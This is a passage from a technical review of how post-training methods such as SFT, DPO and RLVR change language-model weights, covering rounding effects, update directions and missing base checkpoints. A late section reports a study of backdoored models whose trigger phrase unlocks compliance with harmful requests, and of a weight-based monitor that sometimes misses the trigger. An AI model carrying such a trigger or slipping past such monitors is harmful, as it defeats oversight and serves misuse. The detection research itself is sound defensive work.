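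Two runs that share only their starting weights would therefore both change mostly small weights, so their changes would overlap more than the baselines predict. Zhu and colleagues found that changed weights coincide with the smallest weights more often than chance, but their Jaccard baseline doesn't correct for this.

The closest thing to a baseline that accounts for weight size comes from robotics. *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* (2026) used only the learning rate and the sizes of the released weights to predict the minimum share of weights that one step would leave unchanged. The prediction held in all twelve runs for which the paper reports the test, across two robot-control models. It covers how many weights change, but not whether two runs change the same ones.

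None of these studies compares overlap with a size-matched baseline, but a rough calculation indicates how much it might matter. Suppose that weights follow a bell curve around zero, and that each run moves every weight by a random amount drawn from a second bell curve, whatever the weight's size. The movements in the two runs are unrelated. If the distance needed to change a stored value is proportional to the weight's size, and the runs change shares $d_1$ and $d_2$ of the weights, the share that changes in both is

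$$d_1 + d_2 - \frac{2}{\pi}\arccos\left(\cos\frac{\pi d_1}{2}\,\cos\frac{\pi d_2}{2}\right)$$

For the two seeds, $d_1 = d_2 = 0.367$, and the formula gives 0.230. Dividing by 0.367 gives an overlap of 63%, while Mukherjee and colleagues measured 60.5%.

| Comparison | Chance, ignoring size | Calculated from size alone | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, two seeds | 36.7% | 63% | 60.5% |
| DPO, two datasets (from the sparser run's side) | 36.7% | 83% | 67.1% |
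| DPO and PRIME (from DPO's side) | 23.0% | 75% | 59.1% |
| Five RLVR runs, Jaccard | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.58 |

Weight size alone could account for all the overlap in the first three rows and about four-fifths of the excess over chance in the last. The calculation is crude and predicts too much overlap in the second and third rows, perhaps because Mukherjee and colleagues' tolerance of 10⁻⁵ ignores some changes in the smallest weights and because real weights don't follow an exact bell curve. It can't establish how much of the overlap comes from size, but it makes the published figures weak evidence that training preferentially changes a special set of weights.

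A researcher could test directly, with little compute, whether weight size explains the overlap. Many weights in a matrix share exactly the same bf16 value, so the test would shuffle the "changed" marks among weights with identical starting values and measure the overlap again. Any original overlap above the shuffled level would have a cause other than size.

Size could also produce the stripes, if some rows contain smaller weights than their neighbours. Zhu and colleagues do not report whether they do.

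Their most direct experiment has the same ambiguity. They rewrote two layers of Qwen3-4B-Base by rotating the internal coordinates of the attention heads, and in one of those layers they also reordered the heads. Neither change affects what the model computes. After reinforcement learning, the overlap in changed weights with an ordinary run fell to chance in those two layers and stayed high in the others. This is good evidence that the stored values of the starting model determine where visible changes fall. But rotation also changes which individual weights are small, and reordering moves them to new positions, so the overlap would also fall to chance if it depended only on weight size.

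Under either explanation, the location of the changed weights is a poor guide to the method. If the starting weights largely decide which stored values change, then DPO, GRPO and a gentle SFT run from the same model should change similar sets of values. The overlap between DPO and PRIME is consistent with this. A stronger test would compare SFT and RLVR updates that start from one base and change the same share of weights, but none of these studies does so. The directions of the updates may also depend on the base, since Qi and colleagues found that SFT and reinforcement learning updates trained separately from one base were more aligned than updates from successive stages.

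### What changed embedding rows reveal

The model looks up a token's row in the embedding matrix only when that token appears in its input. If the model has a separate output head, the rows for tokens that never appear in the training text get no gradient. The changed rows then give a partial list of the tokens in the training data.

*Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) used this property to find tokens that rarely appeared in a model's training data. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step, which pulls these tokens' rows towards zero over a long pretraining run. The effect is usually much smaller in post-training. At R1-Zero's learning rate and a common decay setting of 0.01, 10,000 steps would shrink an unused row by about 0.03%, too little to change most of its bf16 values.

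Comparing each token's row before and after training can show what the fine-tuning data was about. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) found that the rows that changed most belonged to tokens that were rare in pretraining but common in the fine-tuning data. For example, fine-tuning on metal-containing molecules changed the rows for transition metals. In *Adapting Large Language Models to Low-Resource Tibetan* (2025), the embeddings and output head changed more than any other matrix, but this may be partly due to their size, because the study compared raw norms, which tend to be higher for large matrices.

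The same comparison might reveal when a developer introduced a chat format. Chat models use special tokens to mark where each turn begins and ends, and those tokens may hardly appear in pretraining. A large change in their rows would suggest that the format arrived in the stage under study. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026), which trained a new token whose row started as a copy of the row for "thing", gives some idea of how visible this change would be. The row moved far from its starting point in Qwen and Gemma models but stayed fairly close in an OLMo model, where the cosine similarity between the starting and final rows was 0.77.

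Changed rows are limited evidence because a row can move even when its token is absent from the training text. Some models use one matrix for both the embeddings and the output head, so every prediction sends a gradient to every row, because raising the probability of one token lowers the others. *To See the Unseen* (2026) found that unused tokens in instruction-tuned models had unusually similar rows, and suggests that instruction tuning may push the rows of rare tokens together. Even a clear set of changed rows may not identify the method, because it reflects the text and its format, which SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning can all share.

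## Do the methods push the weights in different directions?

Two updates can change the same weights and still do different things, because one may raise a weight that the other lowers. Zhu and colleagues make the strongest case that the methods differ in direction. They argue that RLVR avoids the principal directions of the base model, while SFT targets them. These directions come from applying SVD to a base matrix itself, not to the update:

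$$W_0 = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

The principal directions are the $u_i$ and $v_i$ of the strongest few routes, those with the largest $\sigma_i$.

### The theory behind the claim

Zhu and colleagues reach their conclusion in three steps:

1. RLVR trains on the model's own answers, and the clip or KL penalty in its objective keeps the new probabilities close to the old ones. A training step $\Delta$ therefore satisfies roughly $\tfrac12 \Delta^\top F \Delta \le K$, where $K$ is a small limit on the KL divergence. The matrix $F$, called the Fisher information, measures how strongly each direction of weight change alters the model's output probabilities. Directions with a strong effect have high curvature.
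2. Pretraining has given the weights a structure in which some directions have much higher curvature than others. The limited step goes along low-curvature directions, away from the principal ones.
3. Rounding to bf16 hides the smallest changes, so the update looks sparse.

The mathematics supports less than the second step claims. It limits the size of the update, and from that limit it follows that the principal directions can't rotate far:

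$$\sin\theta \le \frac{\|\Delta W\|_2}{\sigma_k - \sigma_{k+1}}$$

Here $\theta$ is the largest angle by which the top $k$ directions rotate, and $\|\Delta W\|_2$ is the strength of the update's strongest direction. The two-by-two base matrix from the first section has routes of strength 4 and 3, and its update has strength 0.05, so the strongest route can rotate by at most about 2.9°. It actually rotates by about 1.3° on the output side. An update a hundred times smaller could rotate it by at most 0.03°. The theorem predicts that small updates rotate the principal directions little, whether they come from SFT, DPO or random noise.

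Limiting a step's total effect also doesn't determine its direction. Adam computes the step from the gradient, which tends to be largest where a weight change alters the outputs most.

### Rotation measurements

Zhu and colleagues measured two things for each matrix. The first was the set of principal angles between the top $k$ directions before and after training, given by $\cos\theta_i = \sigma_i(U_{0,k}^\top U_{+,k})$, where the columns of $U_{0,k}$ and $U_{+,k}$ are the top output directions before and after. The second was the spectral drift, the relative change in the singular values:

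$$\text{drift} = \frac{\|\sigma(W_+) - \sigma(W_0)\|_2}{\|\sigma(W_0)\|_2}$$

Both were consistently small after RLVR and much larger after SFT, on three models that all derive from Alibaba's Qwen series. *On the Geometry of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) repeated the comparison with controlled runs on Qwen3-8B, and found on-policy distillation in between:

| Method | Weights unchanged in bf16 (%) | Rotation in a representative layer | Spectral drift |
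|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 8.1 | above 10° | about 10⁻³ |
| On-policy distillation | 51.6 | about 1° | about 10⁻⁴ |
| RLVR | 77.2 | below 0.5° | about 10⁻⁵ |

Update size alone could produce this ordering. Spectral drift cannot exceed the relative size of the update, and Qi and colleagues measured the sizes for one of Zhu and colleagues' pipelines, Klear-Reasoner-8B. Its SFT stage changed the weights by 29% of their norm and its reinforcement learning stage by 0.2%, about 145 times less. A gap that large would make the SFT rotation look large by comparison even if both updates pointed in random directions.

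Updates of similar size change the singular values by similar amounts. Qi and colleagues measured the largest change in any singular value as a percentage of the matrix's largest singular value. For SFT on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an update with a relative size of 0.6%, this change averaged 0.04%. For RAFT, which trains on the model's own correct answers, it was 0.02%, with a relative size of 0.5% from the same base. For Zephyr's DPO stage, it was 0.03%, with a relative size of 0.7%. These are only three updates, but they show little sign of a large difference between methods when update size is similar.

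Zhu and colleagues also found small rotations after DPO and SimPO. Both methods train on answers written in advance, so training on the model's own answers doesn't explain these rotations, but low learning rates would.

Two other studies report the same contrast but don't separate it from the size of the weight change. *ISO* (2026) paired each base direction with the trained direction of the same rank, and found mild rotation after RLVR and rotation of nearly 90 degrees after SFT. It reasonably treats its plots as qualitative, because two directions of almost equal strength can swap ranks after a tiny change. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) measured internal activations instead of weights and found that they also rotated less after reinforcement learning than after SFT.

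### Does RLVR avoid the principal weights?

Zhu and colleagues also asked which individual weights changed. They rebuilt each base matrix from its top $k$ routes and marked the largest entries of the result as principal weights. If $M$ is the set of weights that changed and $M_{\text{princ}}$ the principal set, the overlap is

$$\frac{|M_{\text{princ}} \cap M|}{|M|}$$

The overlap with the principal weights expected by chance equals the share of all weights that are principal. RLVR's overlap with the principal weights was below chance, and its overlap with the smallest weights was above chance.

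Rounding would produce both results. Entries that are large in the rebuilt matrix are usually large in the original, so bf16 hides more of their changes. The few principal weights that did change were mostly small, which rounding would also produce.

The mask test can't reveal much about SFT either. In the Qwen3-8B comparison, SFT changed 92.7% of the weights. If a mask covers 30% of all weights, its overlap with the changed weights must be between 24.5% and 32.4%, regardless of which weights changed. The measured overlap with small weights was 31.9% for SFT and 73.5% for RLVR. Zhu and colleagues base the claim that SFT targets principal weights partly on earlier methods that deliberately restricted SFT to those weights.

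A training experiment avoids part of this problem, because it fixes the trainable weights in advance. Zhu and colleagues ran RLVR on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B while allowing only some weights to change:

| Trainable weights | Share of weights (%) | Accuracy after 320 steps (%) | Accuracy after 500 steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 57.4 | 58.6 |
| Principal only | 50 | 53.8 | 55.4 |
| Non-principal only | 50 | 55.4 | 56.9 |
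| Small only | 59 | 56.7 | 57.8 |
| Non-principal or small | 74 | 56.2 | 58.4 |
| Random | 74 | 55.3 | 56.9 |

Accuracy is the average over four mathematics tests, two of which have only 30 problems. Training the principal half gave the worst result, but it was only about 1.5 points behind the other half. There are no error bars, and no run trained a random 50% of the weights for comparison. Rounding may contribute here too. The model runs in bf16 during training, so small changes to large weights don't affect its behaviour until they cross a rounding boundary, and this alone would make a run restricted to principal weights learn more slowly.

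### Rotating the base weights

The experiment that rotated attention heads in Qwen3-4B-Base is what Zhu and colleagues consider their causal test. If $R$ is a rotation matrix, with copies for each head, the value and output matrices become

$$W_v' = W_v R, \qquad W_o' = W_o R$$

The two rotations cancel when the head computes its output, because $R R^\top = I$.

They interpret the drop in overlap to chance level in the rotated layers as evidence that disrupting the model's geometry destroys the bias. But the rotation preserves the geometry that the theory describes and changes only how it is expressed in the matrix's individual entries. The singular values and the directions on the side facing the rest of the network stay the same, and the directions inside the head turn together with $R$. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether principal directions steer the update. A direct test would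 rotate the update from the ordinary run by $R$ and compare its direction with that of the update from the rotated model.

### Forcing the update towards or away from principal directions

Some LoRA variants choose their starting directions from the base matrix. PiSSA starts from the strongest directions and MiLoRA from the weakest, so the theory predicts that RLVR should work badly with PiSSA and well with MiLoRA. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR*, trained the same 1.5-billion-weight model with both. Before RLVR, the model averaged 40.5% on six mathematics tests. Full fine-tuning raised this to 44.9% and ordinary LoRA to 42.5%. With PiSSA the average fell to 0.2%, as predicted, but with MiLoRA it also fell, to 18.0%.

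Yin and colleagues explain MiLoRA's collapse by its starting values, which are so close to zero that the gradient dominates and pulls the update into the principal directions. But ordinary LoRA also starts with an update of exactly zero, and it didn't collapse. Both failures left the model far worse than it was before training, which suggests unstable training more than a poor choice of directions. Zhu and colleagues saw a milder version, in which PiSSA matched ordinary LoRA at low learning rates but often collapsed at high ones.

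Full fine-tuning is the more relevant case because it doesn't constrain the update's direction. Yin and colleagues found that the update's energy was spread evenly over the base model's singular directions, from strongest to weakest, so it neither targeted nor avoided the principal ones.

An update spread evenly across all directions can still seem to avoid the principal ones, since most directions aren't principal. If the top 10% of directions on each side count as principal, a random update to a square matrix has 81% of its energy outside them on both sides. *GCPO* (2026) tracked the excess overlap with principal directions during training. It found that the overlap sometimes spikes in single RLVR steps, often shortly before accuracy drops, and that deliberately amplifying it lowers accuracy further. Large movements along principal directions do seem to damage a model, but RLVR updates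 don't always avoid them.

### Measuring curvature directly

Zhu and colleagues used principal weights as a stand-in for high-curvature directions because they considered curvature too expensive to measure. Shiromani (2026), in *What a Weight Update Buys*, measured it with one calculation per update. The result, which he calls leverage, compares an update's effect on the model's next-token probabilities with that of random updates $z$ of the same size:

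$$\rho = \frac{\Delta^\top F\, \Delta}{\mathbb{E}_z\left[z^\top F\, z\right]}$$

An update that avoided high-curvature directions would have a leverage below 1. The released RLVR updates had leverages of 388 to 1,508, compared with 5.4 to 5.7 for SFT and 378 to 22,570 for DPO. The RLVR updates therefore changed the outputs far more per unit of weight change than a random update would, which is hard to reconcile with the low-curvature step in the theory.

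Leverage doesn't identify the method either, because it also varies with how far the weights moved. In controlled SFT and DPO runs, leverage fell as the weights moved further. In the released models, the SFT updates moved the weights by about 15% of their norm and the RLVR updates by about 0.1%. Leverage differs about a hundredfold between these SFT and RLVR updates, but the RLVR updates had only 1.2 to 4.5 times the leverage of a controlled SFT run on Qwen2.5-7B at the same distance.

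The recipe can matter more than that. When Shiromani repeated the published DPO recipe for OLMo 2 1B, the leverage came within 4% of the released model's. A plainer DPO recipe from the same starting checkpoint gave leverage five to six times lower, mainly because of its loss variant and smaller batches. Training without a 32-bit master copy of the weights lowered leverage up to sevenfold.

### Rescaling, remixing and leaving the base directions

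Qi and colleagues compared directions in a way that doesn't depend on the size of the update. They rewrote each update in the base matrix's own singular directions, using

$$P = U_0^\top\, \Delta W\, V_0$$

where the columns of $U_0$ and $V_0$ are the base matrix's output and input directions. They then split the update into three parts:

$$\Delta W_{\text{diag}} = U_0\, \operatorname{diag}(P)\, V_0^\top$$

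$$\Delta W_{\text{off}} = U_0\,(P - \operatorname{diag}(P))\,V_0^\top$$

$$\Delta W_{\text{null}} = \Delta W - U_0 P V_0^\top$$

The first part of the update rescales existing routes. The second connects the input of one route to the output of another. The third lies outside the base directions. The squared norms of the three parts add up to the squared norm of the whole update.

In the two-by-two example, the base routes run along the coordinate axes, with strengths 3 and 4. The update's 0.03 entry raises the first strength to 3.03, which is rescaling. Its 0.04 entry sends input from the second route to the output of the first, which is remixing. Rescaling accounts for 36% of the update's energy and remixing for 64%.

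An update to a square matrix can't leave the base directions, because they already cover every possible input and output. But many matrices aren't square. The key matrix in Llama 3 8B takes 4,096 inputs and produces 1,024 outputs, so 3,072 input directions have no effect on its output until an update starts to use them.

Qi and colleagues applied this to 12 training chains from eight model families, covering SFT, DPO, PPO, GRPO and several other methods. Training hardly changed the profile of singular values. The cosine similarity between the profiles before and after training was always above 0.9999, even for the SFT update with a relative size of 29%. However, this measure is insensitive, because the largest singular values dominate it and multiplying every singular value by the same factor leaves it at exactly 1.

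They then removed the rescaling part of each update and retested the models on five mathematics benchmarks. In 24 of the 25 training stages that had improved the score by at least a point, the score stayed within 4.3 points of the full model's. In most of these stages, rescaling accounted for at most 1.1% of the update's energy, so removing it could hardly have mattered. Removing a random component of equal size had similarly small effects.

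Only two SFT updates had much rescaling to remove:

| Model after SFT | Energy in rescaling (%) | Base score | Full score | Score without rescaling | Score without a random part of equal size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 20.4 | 31.3 | 49.2 | 28.9 | 44.2 |
| Klear-Reasoner-8B-SFT | 14.9 | 21.2 | 60.4 | 56.1 | 45.2 |

Without the rescaling part of its update, the distilled model performed worse than its base. It often got stuck reconsidering its answer, and the average number of times it wrote "Wait" rose from 46 to 172. Removing the rescaling part hurt Klear-Reasoner much less than removing a random part. A large rescaling share may therefore be a sign of heavy distillation, but two examples can't establish that, and other SFT updates almost as large had hardly any rescaling.

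The other two parts don't identify the method, because the shape of the matrices determines how the energy divides between them. A random update to an $m$-by-$n$ matrix has an expected share of $1 - \min(m,n)/\max(m,n)$ outside the base directions. Averaging this over the seven matrices in each layer gives values very close to the measured ones:

| Model | Share outside base directions, random update (%) | After SFT (%) | After a later stage (%) |
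|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 26.9 | 26.5 | DPO 26.4, RLVR 26.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 52.0 | 50.1 | PPO 51.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 52.0 | 49.2 | DPO 49.4 |

Qi and colleagues did find a less clear-cut difference between the methods when they kept only one part of the weight update, either the part that remixes the base directions or the part that leaves them. With reinforcement learning, either part alone usually recovered much of the gain. Reinforcement learning applied directly to the base raised Xiaomi's MiMo-7B from 9.6% to 49.7%, and each part alone scored 37% to 40%. SFT results varied more. For Klear-Reasoner, each part alone scored under 10%, worse than the base, while the full update scored 56.1%. That may again reflect size, since keeping only one part of a very large update is more likely to break a model than keeping one part of a small update.

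### Why the two studies disagree

Zhu and colleagues measured how far training had moved the base directions and which stored values had changed. Both measurements depend strongly on the size of the update, which was usually much larger for SFT in their comparisons. Qi and colleagues measured what share of each update went where, which removed the effect of size, and the difference between SFT and reinforcement learning largely disappeared.

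The two studies also divided the directions differently. Remixing includes exchanges among the strongest routes, which Zhu and colleagues would count as principal, so an update can have almost no rescaling and still fall mainly on principal directions. Qi and colleagues don't report how much of the remixing involves the strongest routes, so their results don't directly refute the claim about principal directions.

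Qi and colleagues also compared updates from different projects that started from the same base, by measuring the cosine between their remixing parts. All but one of the cosines were between 0.003 and 0.146, small but above chance. Pairs of reinforcement learning updates (0.003 to 0.037) were no more alike than pairs of one SFT and one reinforcement learning update (0.009 to 0.146). If RLVR had a characteristic direction, the reinforcement learning pairs should have had higher cosines.

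The exception was a pair of Qwen3-14B models, one trained with SFT and one with GRPO, whose cosine was 0.98. Qi and colleagues conclude that the algorithm hardly affects the direction when data and computation are matched. A mismatched base is a more likely explanation. They subtracted Qwen3-14B, which Alibaba had already post-trained, while Zhu and colleagues list Qwen3-14B-Base as the starting point. Both differences would then contain Alibaba's post-training, the same problem that probably affected Bai and colleagues' count of changed weights.

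The sizes of the updates fit this explanation. The GRPO update was 8.25% of the weights' norm and the SFT update was 8.4%, whereas all but one of the other reinforcement learning updates made directly from a base were 0.1% to 0.5%. The exception, a web-research agent at 8.1%, also has a disputed base. Qi and colleagues subtracted Qwen3-8B-Base, but Zhu and colleagues list the base as the post-trained Qwen3-8B. If the GRPO difference were almost entirely an offset shared with the SFT difference, and SFT had added a change at right angles to it, the cosine between the two updates would be 8.25/8.4, or 0.98. This explanation is inferred from published figures, and subtracting the other base would confirm it or rule it out.

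### Same data, different losses

In *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*, Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) made a comparison that isn't possible with released checkpoints. They had a stronger model write four answers to each of a set of mathematics problems, then trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on these answers separately with each of six losses. They used rank-32 LoRA on the attention matrices only, with the same random starting values for every loss. They later added online GRPO, in which the model writes its own answers. The cosine measures how closely the direction of each update matches that of the SFT update. The angle is the median, over 144 matrices, of the smallest angle between the two updates' ten strongest output directions.

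| Loss | How it differs from SFT | Cosine with SFT | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| RFT | Drops wrong answers | 0.977 | 6.7° |
| RIFT | Weights answers by reward | 0.967 | 8.2° |
| Offline GRPO | Weights answers by their score relative to others for the same prompt | about 0.74 | 18.5° |
| DFT | Multiplies each token's loss by the probability the model gives it | 0.572 | 26.7° |
| DPO | Trains on pairs of right and wrong answers | about 0.06 | 54.6° |
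| Online GRPO | Trains on the model's own answers | 0.025 | – |

SFT, RFT and RIFT produced almost the same update, perhaps because RFT and RIFT had little opportunity to differ from SFT. The roughly 40,000 problems yielded only about 1,800 pairs for DPO, so the stronger model may rarely have given both right and wrong answers to the same problem.

The low cosines for DPO and online GRPO may not be due to the loss alone, because both runs differed from SFT in other ways. DPO used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, a tenth of the rate for the other offline losses, because higher rates made it diverge. It also had about 40 times fewer examples. Two SFT runs whose learning rates differed tenfold had updates with a cosine of about 0.55. That is well above DPO's 0.06, so the learning rate alone probably doesn't explain DPO's direction, but the effect of the small dataset is unknown.

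The learning rate for online GRPO is unclear. Nikolich and colleagues give it as 10⁻⁶ in one place, describe it as the same as SFT's (5 × 10⁻⁶) in another, and list 10 × 10⁻⁶ among the limitations. The run was also shorter (600 steps rather than 1,000) and used one random seed.

The random seed can strongly affect the direction of the update. Two runs with the same loss and different seeds had a cosine of only 0.07 at the lowest learning rate and 0.36 at the highest. At the lowest rate, changing the seed rotated the update about as much as switching from SFT to DPO did. LoRA starts with one of its two thin matrices filled with random numbers, so the update acts on a different random set of input directions for each seed. Full fine-tuning has no such matrix, so the seed may have a smaller effect there. However, Altaf's fully fine-tuned DPO models overlapped no more across seeds than with a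 control trained on partly swapped labels.

Online GRPO and online DAPO are closely related RLVR algorithms that both train on the model's own answers. If such training pushed weights in a characteristic direction, their updates should have been similar, but the cosine similarity between them was −0.16.

Across seeds, the strongest output direction of a LoRA update agreed at 0.99, while the strongest input direction agreed at only 0.07. Between losses, the strongest output directions of SFT, RFT and RIFT agreed at 0.97 to 0.98. Those of offline GRPO agreed with them at about 0.79, and DPO's agreed at 0.11. For a model trained with LoRA, comparing output directions is therefore more likely to reveal a difference between losses than comparing whole updates. Nikolich and colleagues have not yet run the DPO comparison at a matched learning rate, which would show how much of DPO's low agreement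 comes from the loss.

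## What can be read when some checkpoints are missing?

Most of the measurements so far compare two checkpoints with one training stage between them. Developers often publish less. Some release only the base and final models, with several stages in between, and some release a final model without naming its base. Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024), in *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, found that over 60% of the models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing weights, lacked information about which model they came from.

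### Only the base and the final model

OLMo 2 1B shows how unequal the stages can be, because its developers published a checkpoint after each one. Altaf measured all three updates:

| Stage | Size relative to the weights | Weights with identical stored values | Stable rank, as a fraction of the maximum | Directions stronger than rounding noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base to SFT | 9.8% | 0.0% | 0.080 | – |
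| SFT to DPO | 0.4% | 38.8% | 0.012 | 13% |
| DPO to reinforcement learning | 0.3% | 51.6% | 0.013 | 3% |

The last column compares each update with a simulation of bf16 rounding error alone. Even with checkpoints from immediately before and after the reinforcement learning stage, 97% of the update's directions are no stronger than rounding could have produced.

The 0.0% in the first row probably makes SFT look denser than it was, because the starting checkpoint holds 32-bit numbers, which almost never equal a bf16 number exactly. The true share of unchanged values is likely closer to that in six other instruction-tuned models, where updates were 6% to 13% and 1.5% to 3.1% of the stored values were identical.

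The update from base to final model had the same size and stable rank as the SFT update, to within 0.001. This is what one would expect if the stages push the weights in unrelated directions, because the sizes of updates at right angles add like the sides of a right-angled triangle:

$$\sqrt{9.8^2 + 0.4^2 + 0.3^2} \approx 9.81$$

Qi and colleagues tested whether the stages' updates are at right angles in 12 cases where a later stage followed SFT. They compared the parts of the two updates that remix the base model's directions and found cosines below 0.008. Unrelated updates of this size would also have cosines near zero, so they compared each cosine with the value expected by chance. Six were slightly negative, three were slightly positive, and three were no different from chance.

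They interpret the negative values as reinforcement learning partly reversing SFT, but the reversal is tiny. The later stage was at most 17% as large as the total update, so a cosine of −0.008 would undo only about 0.14% of the SFT update.

An example with eight weights near 0.01 shows how a dense stage hides a sparse one. The numbers count steps between neighbouring bf16 values.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
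|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in SFT | +14 | −6 | +21 | +6 | −11 | −17 | +9 | −12 |
| Change in reinforcement learning | 0 | +1 | 0 | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total change | +14 | −5 | +21 | +7 | −11 | −17 | +9 | −12 |

Reinforcement learning left 75% of the weights unchanged, but the total update changed every weight. The SFT and reinforcement learning updates are perpendicular, and the second is about 4% as large as the total. The norm of the total is 36.69, compared with 36.66 for SFT alone. The two upper rows can't be recovered from the bottom row alone, because a single SFT run could have produced the same eight numbers. Knowing that the two updates are perpendicular doesn't help either, because a total can be split into two perpendicular parts in infinitely many ways.

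Rank measures have the same problem. In four of Qi and colleagues' chains, the stable rank from base to final model is almost exactly the SFT value, whatever the later stage looked like:

| Model | Size of SFT update | Size of later update | Stable rank: SFT | Stable rank: later stage | Stable rank: base to final | Mathematics score: base, SFT, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath 7B | 3.0% | 0.2% | 64.4 | 18.3 | 64.5 | 4.6, 22.1, 25.5 |
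| MiMo-7B | 18.9% | 0.3% | 382.1 | 69.3 | 382.1 | 9.6, 65.6, 69.1 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 24.8% | 0.2% | 200.4 | 25.7 | 200.4 | 7.3, 61.1, 68.2 |
| Klear-Reasoner-8B | 29.0% | 0.2% | 277.5 | 89.4 | 277.5 | 21.2, 60.4, 71.7 |

A hidden stage can still matter to a model's scores. Klear-Reasoner's reinforcement learning was less than a hundredth the size of its SFT but added 11 points, more than a fifth of the total gain. An auditor with only the base and final weights would see no sign of it.

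A sparse difference between the base and final models is more informative than a dense one. After an ordinary SFT stage, the difference would be sparse only if a later stage returned most weights exactly to their base values, and the near-zero cosines suggest that later stages don't do this. So if most stored values match the base, every stage in between probably changed the weights only slightly.

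However, several stages that each leave many weights unchanged can together leave far fewer unchanged. In OLMo 2 1B, if the DPO and reinforcement learning stages changed unrelated sets of weights, about 20% of the weights would be unchanged after both. If every weight that changed in the second stage had also changed in the first, about 39% would be. The 20% figure is close to the 18.8% that Zhu and colleagues measured after one SFT run on Qwen3-14B.

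The combined difference does reveal something about the training content. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) took the 20 strongest output directions of the base-to-final difference in two matrices per layer. They ran ordinary chat conversations through the model and looked for the texts that aligned most strongly with each direction, positively or negatively. In OLMo, Qwen and Llama chat models, the directions corresponded to mathematical problem solving, emoji and, less predictably, prompts for the image generator Midjourney.

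A sample of 3,000 examples from OLMo's public training data suggested that Midjourney prompts made up 0.13% of the SFT data and 0.10% of the DPO data. The method had picked up a very rare topic, but because the topic appeared in both stages, finding it couldn't show which stage taught it. The number of directions that match a topic also doesn't follow the amount of data on it. Politics made up 3.7% of the SFT sample, and none of the directions matched it.

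### Finding the right starting checkpoint

All of this assumes that post-training started from the published base. For OLMo 2 1B it didn't. The cosine check in the first section gave zero for all 112 matrices, so the SFT model and the main published base didn't share their random starting values.

Altaf had three mid-training runs as candidates for the true parent. The third matched most closely, but the first two, which the developers describe as exploratory, also reached a cosine of 0.991. The model's documentation doesn't explain the discrepancy, and Altaf had not confirmed its cause with the developers.

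Stable rank would not have revealed the mistake, because it was nearly the same for the unrelated pair (0.077) as for the real SFT update (0.080), compared with 0.336 for a random matrix. The unrelated pair's value is probably low because pretraining gives every model a few strong directions, and subtracting one unrelated model from another leaves the strong directions of both.

A large relative size is a warning, but it can't settle the question on its own:

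| Pair | Cosine | Relative size of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Seven instruction-tuned models and their bases | 0.99 or more | 1.2–12.7% |
| Three Qwen2.5 mathematics and coding models and their bases | 0.20–0.60 | 89–156% |
| OLMo 2 1B SFT and the main published base | 0.00 | about 141%, if their norms are equal |

The mathematics and coding models descend from their bases, but their developers trained them on far more data than an ordinary post-training run uses. One has a larger relative difference from its base than two unrelated models of equal norm would have from each other. Only the cosine similarity between its weights and the base's distinguishes it from a model paired with the wrong base.

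A wrong parent checkpoint is harder to detect when it is close to the right one. If Altaf had used one of the first two mid-training runs, the cosine of 0.991 would have implied an SFT update of about 13% of the weights' norm instead of about 10%, and 13% is still plausible. In the suspected Qwen3-14B mix-up, the difference was 8.25% of the norm. This corresponds to a cosine of about 0.997, which easily passes any check that only tests whether two models are related.

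Counting identical stored values could distinguish between similar candidate parents when the last training stage changed few weights. Zhu and colleagues found that RLVR left 36% to 92% of bf16 values identical to those in the starting model. In the instruction-tuned models that Altaf measured, at most 14% of values matched the pretrained base. If a reinforcement-learned model matches one candidate in 70% of its values and another in 3%, the first is almost certainly its parent. The test requires files in the same number format, and it is weaker for SFT models, which match even their true parent in few values.

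Using the wrong base checkpoint can be worse than using none. *Unmerge* (2026) tests a method that removes knowledge from an image classifier by subtracting part of its fine-tuning update. When *Unmerge* replaced the true starting checkpoint with a different pretrained version of the same network, every variant of the method failed badly. With no checkpoint subtracted, one variant worked as well as it did with the true checkpoint, after an adjustment to the strength of the edit, and another worked somewhat worse.

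### Only the final model

Without a base checkpoint, an analyst can still apply SVD to the final weights, but can learn little about post-training from the singular values because the base model mostly determines them. In Qi and colleagues' chains, the average stable rank of the base models' matrices ranged from 110 to 184. SFT changed it by at most about 3%, and the later stages by at most 0.05%. An average stable rank of 165 could therefore come from a base model that started at 168 and went through heavy SFT, as with Klear-Reasoner, or from a different base model with no post-training.

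Altaf found the same with the entropy effective rank. In Qwen3-0.6B, post-training changed it by 0.13%. A random update of the same size, which left the model unable to solve most school math problems, changed it by 0.5%.

The directions of the final weights hold more information, but not reliably. Zhong and Raghunathan tested this on five models with backdoors, meaning that a secret trigger phrase makes them comply with harmful requests. Another group had planted the backdoors by tampering with the human feedback used in reinforcement learning. The monitor tracks how strongly each input lines up with the strongest directions and raises a flag when a value falls outside the normal range. With directions from the base-to-final difference, it caught every use of the trigger in all five models. With directions from the final weights alone, the results varied widely:

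| Model | Prompts with the trigger flagged | Answers flagged | False alarms on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| trojan1 | 6.7% | 7.4% | 9.7% |
| trojan2 | 100% | 100% | 9.7% |
| trojan3 | 41.2% | 45.1% | 9.8% |
| trojan4 | 6.4% | 43.1% | 10.1% |
| trojan5 | 100% | 100% | 9.7% |

On trojan1, the monitor flagged triggered prompts less often than ordinary text. Zhong and Raghunathan suspect that random structure left over from the models' initial weights masks the signal. All five models came from the same source and the same kind of training, so an analyst with only the final weights couldn't know in advance whether the test would work. Finding a planted behaviour also doesn't show whether SFT or reinforcement learning put it there.

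### Rebuilding a missing base from its fine-tunes

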